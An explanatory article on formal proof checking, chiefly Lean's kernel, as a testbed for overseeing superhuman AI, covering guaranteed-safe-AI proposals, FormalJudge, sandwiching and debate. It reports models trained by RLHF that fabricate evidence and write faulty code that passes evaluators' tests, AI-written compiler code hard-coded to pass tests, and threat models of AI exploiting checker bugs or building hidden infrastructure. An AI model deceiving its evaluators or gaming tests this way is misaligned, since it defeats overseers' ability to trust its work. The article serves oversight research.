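# Formal mathematics as a testbed for overseeing superhuman reasoning

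## How a proof checker works and what overseeing a stronger reasoner requires

Formal mathematics is mathematics written in a language so exact that a computer can check every step of a proof. Mathematicians and computer scientists built the checking software, called proof assistants, to keep errors out of long arguments. AI safety researchers are also interested in it because, as AI systems come to reason better than their supervisors, the supervisors must decide whether to accept work that they could not have produced and may be unable to follow. A formal proof is a rare case in which they can make that decision safely. Some researchers therefore treat it as a model for supervising AI in general. Others value mathematics mainly as a place to test other methods of supervision, and still others think it is an exception and that little from it applies elsewhere.

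### Why approval is a weak signal

Scalable oversight is the general problem of finding ways for people, or weaker AI systems, to supervise AI whose work they could not judge unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) require a method to supply reliable labels, rewards or critiques, and to keep doing so after models pass human level, even when a model has knowledge that its supervisors lack or is acting to mislead them.

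Human approval does not obviously meet that standard. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike pointed out that the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise as AI improves. On harder tasks, raters can still say yes or no, but their answers increasingly depend on how the work looks.

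Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. After training, approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points while their correctness barely changed. On the passage questions, under one of the two reward schemes, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. For programs, the rate rose by 18.3 points. The models had learned to fabricate supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that still passed the few simple tests an evaluator was likely to try. The models were tiny by present standards and the judges were in a hurry, so the exact figures now matter less than the direction of the change.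 The direction matters because a supervisor of superhuman work is in the same position as those judges, however much time the supervisor has.

Experienced mathematicians form a first opinion of a proof from what Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, call its "smell", well before they have checked the steps. This works because people who lack the right intuitions tend to write proofs with visible flaws. Language models learn to produce text that resembles correct proofs, so their proofs can look flawless even when the argument is nonsense. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level problems with human graders, the models of the time almost never declined to answer, and offered convincing but incorrect proofs instead of admitting that they were stuck. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that produces 100 papers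 a day. Because they all come from one source, reputation gives a reader no grounds for trusting one more than another. The paper favors a system that produces ten a year, each with a formally verified proof.

### What the kernel computes

In a proof assistant, definitions, statements and proofs are all written as code, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each proof is valid. The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its shared library, Mathlib, now holds nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

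Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a term, or expression, of that type. In programming, a type is the kind of thing an expression can be. For example, 3 has the type of natural numbers, and a function from letters to numbers has its own type. Lean's textbook describes a proposition as a type whose members are its proofs, so a false proposition is a type with no members. "If P then Q" is the type of functions that turn any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof of "P and Q" is a proof of P paired with a proof of Q. Proving a statement means writing a term of the corresponding type, and Lean checks the proof by working out the term's type and seeing whether it matches.

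Here is a complete theorem, that "P and Q" implies "Q and P":

```lean
theorem and_swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

Everything between the colon and the `:=` is the statement. The second line is the proof: a function that takes a proof `h` of "P and Q", pulls out its right and left halves, and pairs them again in the opposite order. Lean's front end first fills in some details that the author may leave out, such as which two propositions `And.intro` is to join. Then the kernel computes types from the inside out:

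| Part of the proof | Type the kernel computes |
|---|---|
| `h` | P ∧ Q |
| `And.right h` | Q |
| `And.left h` | P |
| `And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)` | Q ∧ P |
| `fun h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)` | P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P |

Nearly every step here uses one of two rules, which the guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* spells out. For a function, the kernel confirms that the declared input type is a type, introduces a placeholder of that type (here `h`), and computes the type of the body. For an application, it computes the type of the term being applied, which must be a function type, then computes the type of the argument and compares it with the type the function requires. `And.intro` must receive a proof of Q followed by a proof of P, and it does. Finally, the kernel compares the type in the last row with the statement in the first line of the theorem and accepts the proof because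 they agree.

Suppose the author forgets to swap the halves and writes `And.intro (And.left h) (And.right h)`. `And.intro` still requires a proof of Q as its first argument, but `And.left h` has type P. P and Q are distinct placeholders, so the comparison fails and the kernel raises an error. The author might instead tell `And.intro` to build "P and Q". Then every step inside the proof is valid, but the whole proof has type P ∧ Q → P ∧ Q, so the final comparison with the statement fails. The kernel can't treat "P and Q" and "Q and P" as interchangeable because their logical equivalence is what needs to be proved. A rejection means only that this term does not prove this statement, which may still be true.

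Realistic proofs are far too long for anyone to write in this way. Authors instead use tactics, short commands that run programs to build the term. Those programs can be arbitrarily complex and buggy, because the kernel checks the term they produce. The system as a whole is much more complex than the kernel, but only this small, well-delimited core of code has to be trusted. The manual of Rocq, an older proof assistant, calls this arrangement the de Bruijn criterion.

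That core is the main part of the trusted base, which comprises everything that must work correctly for the checker's acceptance of a proof to be reliable. The logic must be consistent, including the three standard axioms that most Lean mathematics uses. The kernel must implement the logic correctly, and the compiler that built the kernel and the hardware that runs it must not corrupt the result. If all this holds, the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Accepting an invalid proof is a worse error than rejecting a valid one, so the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept. Lean's main kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++, which is small enough for others to write their own. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a second complete checker, which can verify all of Mathlib and is 20 to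 50% slower than the original. An error in one kernel may not recur in another, so agreement between them is stronger evidence that a proof is valid than either result alone.

### Finding a proof and checking one

The kernel checks a finished term piece by piece and does not have to find any steps itself, so its work usually grows with the length of what the author wrote. In Lean, though, a short proof can take a long time to check if it requires a large calculation. To tell whether two types agree, the kernel may have to unfold definitions or evaluate a function. But the author has chosen to leave that calculation to the kernel, and can usually write out more of the steps instead.

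No comparable bound holds for finding the proof. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general process can determine whether a given formula of first-order logic, the basic logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", is provable; the blog post *godels lost letter* (2009) reproduces the passage. It follows that no computable formula can give the maximum length of proof a statement could need, based on the statement's length. With such a formula, a machine could check every string of symbols up to that length and so determine whether the statement had a proof, which Turing had ruled out. A short statement may need an enormously long proof, and there is no general way to tell this from the statement.

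Fixing the length in advance makes the search finite but not easy. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50ⁿ strings of length n. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, reprinted in translation in the blog post *Kurt Gödel (1906-1978)* (2006), Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of length n. He saw that a fast method would let machines take over much of the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions. His question is close to what computer scientists now call the P versus NP problem, which is still unsolved and is roughly whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mathematicians have proved only modest results about the difficulty. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* (Buss, 1995) confirmed Gödel's claim that the time needed must grow at least in proportion to the length, which is far slower growth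 than the exponential time needed to try every string.

People, and lately machines, have found particular proofs without a general method for doing so. Oversight relies on the difference in effort between finding a proof and checking it. When a supervisor uses a kernel, the effort of checking depends on the proof's length, not on the insight behind it, so the supervisor's task stays the same in kind however much cleverer the prover is.

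A proof checker doesn't need to trust the prover, because its kernel receives only a term and a type, not the author's name, record or motives. A term of type P is a proof of P even if whoever produced it meant to deceive. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, notes from a lecture at MIT, compare a proof term to a certificate in cryptography, where a verifier checks an object from a party it has no reason to trust. The people checking a proof don't need to understand it either. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem after a year of obsession had left "some small lingering doubts" about it. According to slides by Lean's developers, a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

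A prover's motives don't matter if the checker is sound, but they can matter if its software has flaws. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or tamper with the software around the kernel. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these, it recommends a stricter procedure in which the supervisor writes the statement separately, and a tool called Comparator builds the submission in isolation and then checks that it proves that statement.

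### From hand-made to machine-written proofs

For most of the history of formal proof, people wrote the proofs, and the work was slow. Automath, which the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began in the late 1960s, was among the first languages for writing mathematics that a computer could check. The need for such checking became clearer with the proofs of the four-colour theorem, that four colours suffice for any map, and the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack fruit. Both proofs relied on computations too large to check by hand, and mathematicians were at first suspicious of them. Formal proofs of both followed, and the one for Kepler took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. As late as March 2026, Klowden and Tao estimated that formalizing a proof took five to ten times as long as writing it, but AI was already changing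 that. Hales, who led the Kepler project, lists a formal proof of the prime number theorem from September 2025 and one of Fermat's Last Theorem from September 2026. The company Math Inc. still had to guide its AI past the places where it got stuck on the prime number theorem, while Anthropic's AI generated 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem. Those projects translated proofs that people had already found, but in August 2026 OpenAI published ten new results from an internal model, each with a Lean proof (Kallel and El Louadi, *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, 2026).

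### What the verdict covers

When machines write both the theorem and the proof, it is important to know what a proof checker's acceptance establishes. Kallel and El Louadi separate three questions that the phrase "the proof has been verified" conflates: whether the derivation is valid, whether the formal statement means what people intended, and whether the result matters. A kernel checks only whether the derivation is valid. It can do so because validity is a relation between two pieces of code, the proof and the formal statement, which includes every definition it uses.

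The kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches what people intended, because the intention isn't written in code. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is about positive whole numbers. A careless formal version that allows zero is false, and Klowden and Tao point out that an AI could produce a certified disproof of it. The kernel would be right to accept that disproof, so someone who knows both the mathematics and the formal language has to read the statement and notice that it allows zero. Even Comparator, the strictest check that Lean's manual describes, relies on the statement in the supervisor's own file being the right one.

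A theorem's importance is even further from what a kernel computes. The small theorem about P and Q has a proof as valid as any in Mathlib, but it isn't worth publishing. People in the field must judge whether a theorem is new or deserves attention, which often takes years.

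## The view that AI answers should come with proofs a machine can check

A kernel checks only whether a proof establishes its statement, so a person still has to decide whether the statement is the right one. Some researchers think this is a good way to divide the work of overseeing AI, and they want to extend it far beyond mathematics. Brando Miranda, a computer scientist at Stanford, gives the rule in *Asking the Right Question* (2026) as "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." Miranda's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a long, intricate proof. If the proof is in Lean, a reader has to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. Miranda considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof, so the reader has to study these closely.

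### The argument for requiring proofs

Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher then at Google, was an early advocate. *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2020) proposed training AI to translate ordinary mathematical writing into a form that a machine can check, a task known as autoformalization. The paper was mainly about capability. Szegedy thought autoformalization was a promising way for AI to learn general-purpose reasoning across mathematics and computer science. By 2025 Szegedy also presented it as a route to safety. The description of a TWIML AI interview, *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), contrasts the informal reasoning of language models, which is "prone to errors and subversion", with formal reasoning that is provably correct. Formal work would also supply the checked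 data needed to train models that surpass human scientists in specialized fields. The same checker could help make a model more capable and let people rely on its results.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further. They call proof the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Their reason is that "Regardless of how intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood". Put together, the case runs as follows:

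1. AI systems will produce work that people cannot reliably judge by looking at it.
2. A sound checker accepts a proof only if the proof establishes its statement, however clever or hostile the prover is.
3. Checking proofs is cheap, and AI is making them cheap to write.
4. People can express what they need from a piece of work as a formal statement, and can tell whether that statement is right.
5. Therefore people can safely use work from an AI that they neither understand nor trust, provided that they refuse any work without a checked proof of such a statement.

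The second premise depends on the checking software having no exploitable bugs. Outside mathematics, the view depends mostly on the fourth premise, and supporters disagree about how far that premise holds. Miranda makes the boldest claim, seeing no principled reason why feelings, values and relationships could not be formalized, "Love included", but gives no example of such a formal statement. Miranda also doubts that people can delegate knowing what they want.

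Some true statements have no proof in a given formal system, so a supervisor who follows this policy will sometimes refuse safe work. That makes the policy less useful but not less safe. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find a vulnerability. The lack of a proof doesn't imply this, since a system can be secure even if no one can prove it. Their advice is still reasonable for a supervisor facing a much stronger attacker, because the supervisor can't tell which unproved systems are secure.

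### From theorems to programs and machines

Software is the natural next step after mathematics because a program is an exact object that people can prove theorems about. In a 1998 thesis, the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, a way to run programs from strangers. The owner of a computer sets a rule, and the supplier sends each program with a proof that it obeys the rule. The computer checks the proof before running the program. Early rules were modest, such as type safety, which prevents a program from treating one kind of data as another.

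Tegmark and Omohundro want to use the same arrangement for much more demanding rules, now that AI can find proofs too complex for people to devise. They divide the work into four steps: discovering the necessary algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. People would keep control of the specification, with AI helping them notice missing requirements, and AI would do the other three steps. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark calls this "vericoding" and contrasts it with "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in plain English and accepts code that may have bugs.

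The finished programs would generally be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify easily. A neural network might learn to do a task, and a second AI would then extract what it had learned and rewrite it as code. That step depends on large advances in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs.

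Tegmark and Omohundro propose controlling physical actions with secure hardware that checks a proof before it acts. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and releases the virus from drones. Under their scheme, the design software, computer chips, DNA synthesizer and drones would each require a proof of safety before operating, so protection wouldn't depend on the AI being well-intentioned.

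A proof about a physical action needs a mathematical description of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), whose co-authors include Szegedy, Tegmark and Omohundro, makes this description, called the world model, one of the three parts of its framework. The world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks a certificate showing that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

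For an AI that controls a power grid, for example, the world model would cover demand, generators and faults, and the specification might set a maximum probability of a blackout. *Funded projects*, a page from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes the certificate as an efficiently checkable argument that the controller and the world model together meet the specification. The certificate can take forms other than a Lean proof. One traditional kind is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that shrinks as a system runs and so shows that the system settles down. Finding a suitable function can be very hard, but checking that one works is much easier.

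Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono coined the name "scalable formal oversight" for the wider effort to contain AI with formal methods. Max von Hippel sets out its agenda in *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* (2026). Von Hippel, who co-founded an autoformalization company, suspects that alignment, or giving AI the right goals, may be impossible, and so prefers a method that is "about the box, not the monster you put in it". The method also includes monitors that enforce rules on an agent's actions as it works (von Hippel, *Proofs, Not Prayers*).

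Von Hippel is more cautious than Miranda about the fourth premise. Formal oversight won't stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon, and code that meets its specification may still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to specify. The agenda includes better tools for writing specifications, and von Hippel expects that the other problems can't be solved in practice without them.

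### A compression program with a proof

A recent experiment with zlib, a widely used library for compressing data, shows what such a proof can cover. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Anthropic's Claude convert zlib from the programming language C into Lean with minimal guidance. According to de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Claude wrote a readable version, ran the library's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved theorems about it. With shorter names, the main one looks like this:

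```lean
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) (hsize : data.size < 2^30) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Here `data` is any sequence of bytes, `level` is the compression setting, and `hsize` is the assumption that the data is smaller than about a gigabyte. The last line means that compressing the data and then decompressing the result succeeds and returns exactly the original. The theorem covers every input below the limit at every setting, whereas tests can try only some inputs. Claude chose the limit because it was enough to complete the proof, not because compression requires it, and Lean's developers later presented a version in which the caller sets the limit.

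The theorem doesn't limit the size of the compressed data, so a pair of functions that left the data unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The theorem also doesn't show that other programs can read the compressed files; the evidence for that comes from the existing tests.

The theorem also doesn't cover speed. A program that took a century to finish would satisfy it, and when de Moura wrote, an optimized version and the proof that it matched the first version were still unfinished. Timing can also affect security. De Moura gives the example of an encryption library that returns correct results but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, so an attacker can learn about the key by timing the library. Ruling that out requires a separate theorem, based on a model that includes time.

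The theorem leaves out memory and hardware for a similar reason. In Lean's logic an array of bytes can be arbitrarily long, whereas a real computer can run out of memory. The theorem also doesn't cover the compiler that turns the program into machine code, the runtime (supporting software that manages memory while the program runs), or the processor.

In April 2026 a programmer tested how much these omissions matter and reported the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know that the code was verified, and told Claude to attack it. Over about 19 hours, Claude ran the program more than 105 million times on automatically varied inputs, a method called fuzzing. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs outside it:

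- In Lean's runtime, a request for an enormous block of memory caused a number to wrap around, so the runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then allowed far more data to be written there. A ZIP file of 156 bytes could trigger the error, which affected every version of Lean up to then. Lean's developers fixed it that month.
- The part of the program that reads ZIP archives trusted a file's false claim about its own size and crashed when it ran out of memory. Nobody had proved any theorems about that part.

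Both bugs were in places that the proofs didn't cover, so neither contradicts the theorem. The lack of memory errors in the verified code is impressive for software of this kind, but an attacker needs only one way in. To rely on the whole program, a supervisor would have to understand the theorems and know which parts of the program they cover.

### How much verified software AI can write

Until recently, the amount of labor that proofs required was a strong objection to this approach. Ammann (2026) notes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years. Ammann also cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which off-the-shelf models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. The benchmark supplied the specifications,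 so these figures measure how well AI writes code and proofs but don't measure how well anyone decides what the code should do.

Sometimes an existing program can serve as the specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a test of translating 1,276 statements from a textbook on Rocq into Lean. Software derived each correctness requirement automatically from the original statement, and models produced verified translations of 97% of them. For new software, De Moura similarly recommends writing a simple, slow program that is obviously correct, then having AI write a fast one and prove that the two are equivalent. This approach makes the fourth premise much easier to meet, but only if people already have a version they trust.

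AI has also helped experts with larger projects. Ilya Sergey, of the National University of Singapore, used Claude to verify a safety checker for Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. According to Lean's developers, the project produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days and would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. AI needs less help than it used to. The zlib conversion needed much less than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needed when it was new. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported then that the agent could complete many difficult steps but needed an expert to manage the project.

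Most AI-written software still comes without proofs. Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, and de Moura points out that nobody verified it and that it contains values hard-coded to pass its tests. A proof covering all inputs would have ruled out that shortcut, but it would have required a specification of what a C compiler should do, which is much more complicated than the equation for zlib.

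### Checking an agent's actions against rules

Many everyday tasks produce no program to verify, only a record of what an AI agent did. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to apply formal checking to such records in *FORMALJUDGE*. A language model breaks the user's request into small factual questions and answers those that software can't answer directly from the record. The system then uses Dafny, a language for verified programs, to write rules connecting the answers, and an automatic solver determines whether the agent satisfied all the rules.

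Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a request to book a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel stay starting on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight that lands on March 16 and a hotel from March 15, for a total of $750. The solver confirms that the total is within budget but rejects the booking because the hotel stay starts before the traveler arrives. A language model judging the whole record at once might overlook the one-day difference.

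The example's specification also contains a mistake. The user wanted the hotel booking to start on the arrival day, but the formal rule requires only that it start no earlier than that day. The solver would correctly report that a booking starting on March 17 satisfies the rule, even though the traveler would have no room for one night.

The main experiment used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge records from seven agent models on three benchmarks. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven agents.

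| Benchmark | Judge alone | Judge that can write Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe use of tools | 53–72% | 59–72% | 72–84% |
| Following a user's constraints | 59–74% | 62–76% | 64–82% |
| Detecting deception | 61–71% | 70–80% | 90–97% |

In a separate test of deception, Zhou and colleagues used judges and agents of different sizes from the same family of models. The accuracy of ordinary judges fell from 78–85% on the smallest agents to 62–71% on the largest. FormalJudge's accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, even when a 7-billion-parameter model judged a 72-billion-parameter one, which is the kind of result that scalable oversight needs.

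There are two reasons not to credit all of this to formal proof. First, every quantity in the Paris example is a known number, so a short Python program could check the same rules just as reliably. Much of the advantage over the judge with Python therefore probably comes from breaking the request into small questions. Second, the answers counted as correct came from a majority vote of three leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, the judge in the main experiment. The accuracy figures measure agreement with that panel, so a mistake that all the models tend to make could go unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to how the language model chooses and answers the questions, which the solver can't check.

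### Whether people can model the world accurately enough

In 2024 Andrew Dickson raised a more basic objection to extending proof beyond software. A proof about a physical or social system is a proof about a model of it, and for most of the dangers that worry people, nobody has a model accurate enough for the proof to mean much. For the DNA synthesizer in Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, for example, proving that a new sequence can't hurt anyone would require a mathematical account of how it behaves in living cells, human bodies and a population.

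Omohundro replied in the same discussion that the aim was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. People would design software, cryptography and hardware so that a specified class of attackers provably could not break specified safety rules. Hardware with these protections could limit how much computing power an AI could use and whether it could copy itself. On this account, people need to model only the components they build, which they can design to be easy to model, rather than the whole world.

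Another participant doubted this would work even for computer chips. Chip designers formally verify small parts but rely on randomized testing for the whole, and verifying a single division circuit had taken seven and a half hours of computer time. Omohundro answered that the engineers must already have reasons to believe the whole chip works, and that AI could turn those reasons into a formal proof. That is a good answer for things people have designed, but it doesn't help with the human immune system, because no engineer has such reasons for AI to formalize.

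Omohundro's narrower aim would achieve less if a dangerous AI could avoid the protected infrastructure. One critic suggested that such an AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem, and said that the designs for a safe end state require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure. The period before such a system existed would be the most dangerous.

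Since mid-2024, ARIA has been funding an attempt to put the guaranteed safe AI framework into practice through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple first led. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had cancelled its plan to develop specialized AI for the purpose because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for modelling and verification instead.

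Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme has turned to cybersecurity as its first application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects that share £22 million, with targets that include containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. According to the description of a July 2026 podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple has moved away from the formal-verification agenda toward work on whether AI systems can recognize shared ideas of what is good, but still considers verified software essential.

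ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the lack of international agreement, not to Dickson's objection. Even so, Omohundro's reply is strongest for cybersecurity, because the systems it protects are largely code. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann still hopes that its tools will later help with power grids, medical devices and scientific models. According to the plan, verification of scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

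## The view that mathematics is a place to test other methods of oversight

Most of what people ask of AI has no formal statement for a kernel to check. For example, a patient may want to know whether a treatment is worth its side effects. Researchers who expect most important questions to remain informal are looking for methods that help a person reach the right verdict without a proof, such as having a second AI attack the first one's answer. Testing these methods requires hard questions with known answers, and mathematics has many of them.

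To test an oversight method, experimenters choose questions for which they have the ground truth, meaning answers they know independently of the method. They hide these answers from the judge, the person or weaker model that must decide whether a stronger model's answer is right. The judge uses the method to reach verdicts, which the experimenters compare with the ground truth. Suppose the stronger model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the judge accepts 90 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. The judge is correct 80% of the time, but the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, is 30%. Testing the same judge without the method shows how much the method helped.

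### Sandwiching

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a general design for such tests, called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which a model is potentially better than one group of people but worse than another. The less able group tries to get the model to do the task well, and the more able group provides the standard for comparison. In one of Cotra's examples, people who are fluent in only one of English and French train a model to translate between them, and try to match what bilingual people could get from the same model. The less able group is in the position everyone will be in once AI outperforms all people, so, as Cotra agreed in the discussion under the post, training must not involve the experts or any data from them.

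Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental procedure. The non-experts keep adjusting their approach until they believe the model is doing the task well. The experts grade the result only after that, and the researchers can then revise the method and start again. They want a method that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt, because no experts will be able to grade the result when the model is superhuman.

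In Bowman and colleagues' own trial, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot, and an answer key took the place of the experts. The design requires the model to outperform unaided participants, but on each of the two tasks one participant did better unaided than the model. The researchers left both participants out of the results. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which removed a major difficulty of real oversight, that of knowing when a method has become reliable enough to use.

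Cotra wanted "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving health advice, for which nobody can write a program that scores the answers well enough. The board game Go is a poor test by this standard, because the rules determine who won and training on wins is enough to bring out a model's full ability. Mathematics is a poor fit too, since training with a proof checker could also bring out a model's full ability. Researchers who test oversight on mathematics accept a less typical task because the checker gives them a score they can trust. They have to keep the checker out of training and hide its results from the judge, so that the model's reward comes only from the judge's verdicts.

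### How questioning can replace a written proof

Many of the methods that researchers want to test grew out of work in computer science on how a weak verifier can check the claims of a powerful prover. In the 1980s, computer scientists began to study interactive proofs, in which the verifier asks the prover questions instead of reading a finished argument.

A standard example involves graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs count as the same if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are the same by supplying the renaming, which anyone can check by comparing the lines. To show directly that they differ, the prover would have to rule out every renaming, and for 1,000 points the number of renamings has more than 2,500 digits.

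Questioning offers a shorter way. Take two small graphs:

- Graph A is a hexagon, with lines 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–1.
- Graph B is a pair of triangles, with lines 1–2, 2–3, 3–1, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–4.

Both have six points and six lines, with two lines meeting at every point, so simple counting does not tell them apart. Suppose the verifier can't see any difference and the prover claims that there is one. A round of questioning goes like this:

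1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose a graph. Say it comes up B.
2. The verifier renames the points of B at random and sends the prover the result: 1–4, 1–6, 2–3, 2–5, 3–5 and 4–6.
3. The prover follows the lines from point 1 to 4, then to 6, then back to 1. That is a triangle, so the prover answers "B".
4. The verifier compares the answer with the coin.

Because the graphs differ, a capable prover can answer correctly every time. If they were the same, a randomly renamed copy would be equally likely to have come from either one, and even a prover with unlimited computing power could only guess which. A prover making a false claim would therefore pass one round half the time, and 20 rounds about once in a million. As with a Lean proof, the verifier doesn't need to trust the prover, but the record of the conversation would not convince anyone else because the verifier could have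 made it up.

Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that this kind of questioning lets a polynomial-time verifier check the answer to any problem in the class PSPACE, if the prover has unlimited computing power. A computation is polynomial-time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, which is computer scientists' usual standard for a feasible computation. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, even if it takes exponentially long. One such problem is finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Given a written proof instead, the same verifier can check only problems in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

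Unlike Shamir's verifier, people make mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes a person questioning a language model, where one failed check is enough to reject the claim. Each additional check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. If a person carried out each round of the graph test correctly 99% of the time, a true claim would pass 20 rounds only about 82% of the time.

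Human judgment also causes a more basic problem, because Shamir's result applies to problems with exact mathematical definitions, and nobody has such a definition of what a person would approve of. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the result is false if the computation can consult a "black box", which gives answers without revealing how it reaches them. A human judge is a black box of this kind. They add that the verifier can still check the computation if two provers compete.

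### From interactive proofs to debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had already proposed such a competition as a way to train AI. Two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and each model learns to win. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

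To see how much this could achieve, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program H. If Alice gives one argument x about a question q and H checks it, the method can settle questions in NP. Letting Bob reply with y makes the condition for Alice to win stricter:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

That is, Alice needs an argument x that H still accepts after every possible reply y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate with perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE.

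Their example is counting primes. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must split the claim in two, Bob picks the half that is wrong, and they repeat this until one number is left.

| Alice's claim | How Alice splits it | The part Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes in 0–15 | 4 in 0–7 and 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 3 primes in 8–15 | 1 in 8–11 and 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
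| 2 primes in 12–15 | 1 in 12–13 and 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 1 prime in 14–15 | 0 at 14 and 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge confirms that Alice's numbers add up, sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the primes below a billion would take 30 rounds. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to pick.

Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies, and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. The results suggest that a judge's ability need not limit what AI can learn from the judge. But they assume that Bob always knows which half is wrong, which in the example requires knowing the true number of primes in every range.

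### Flaws that neither debater can find

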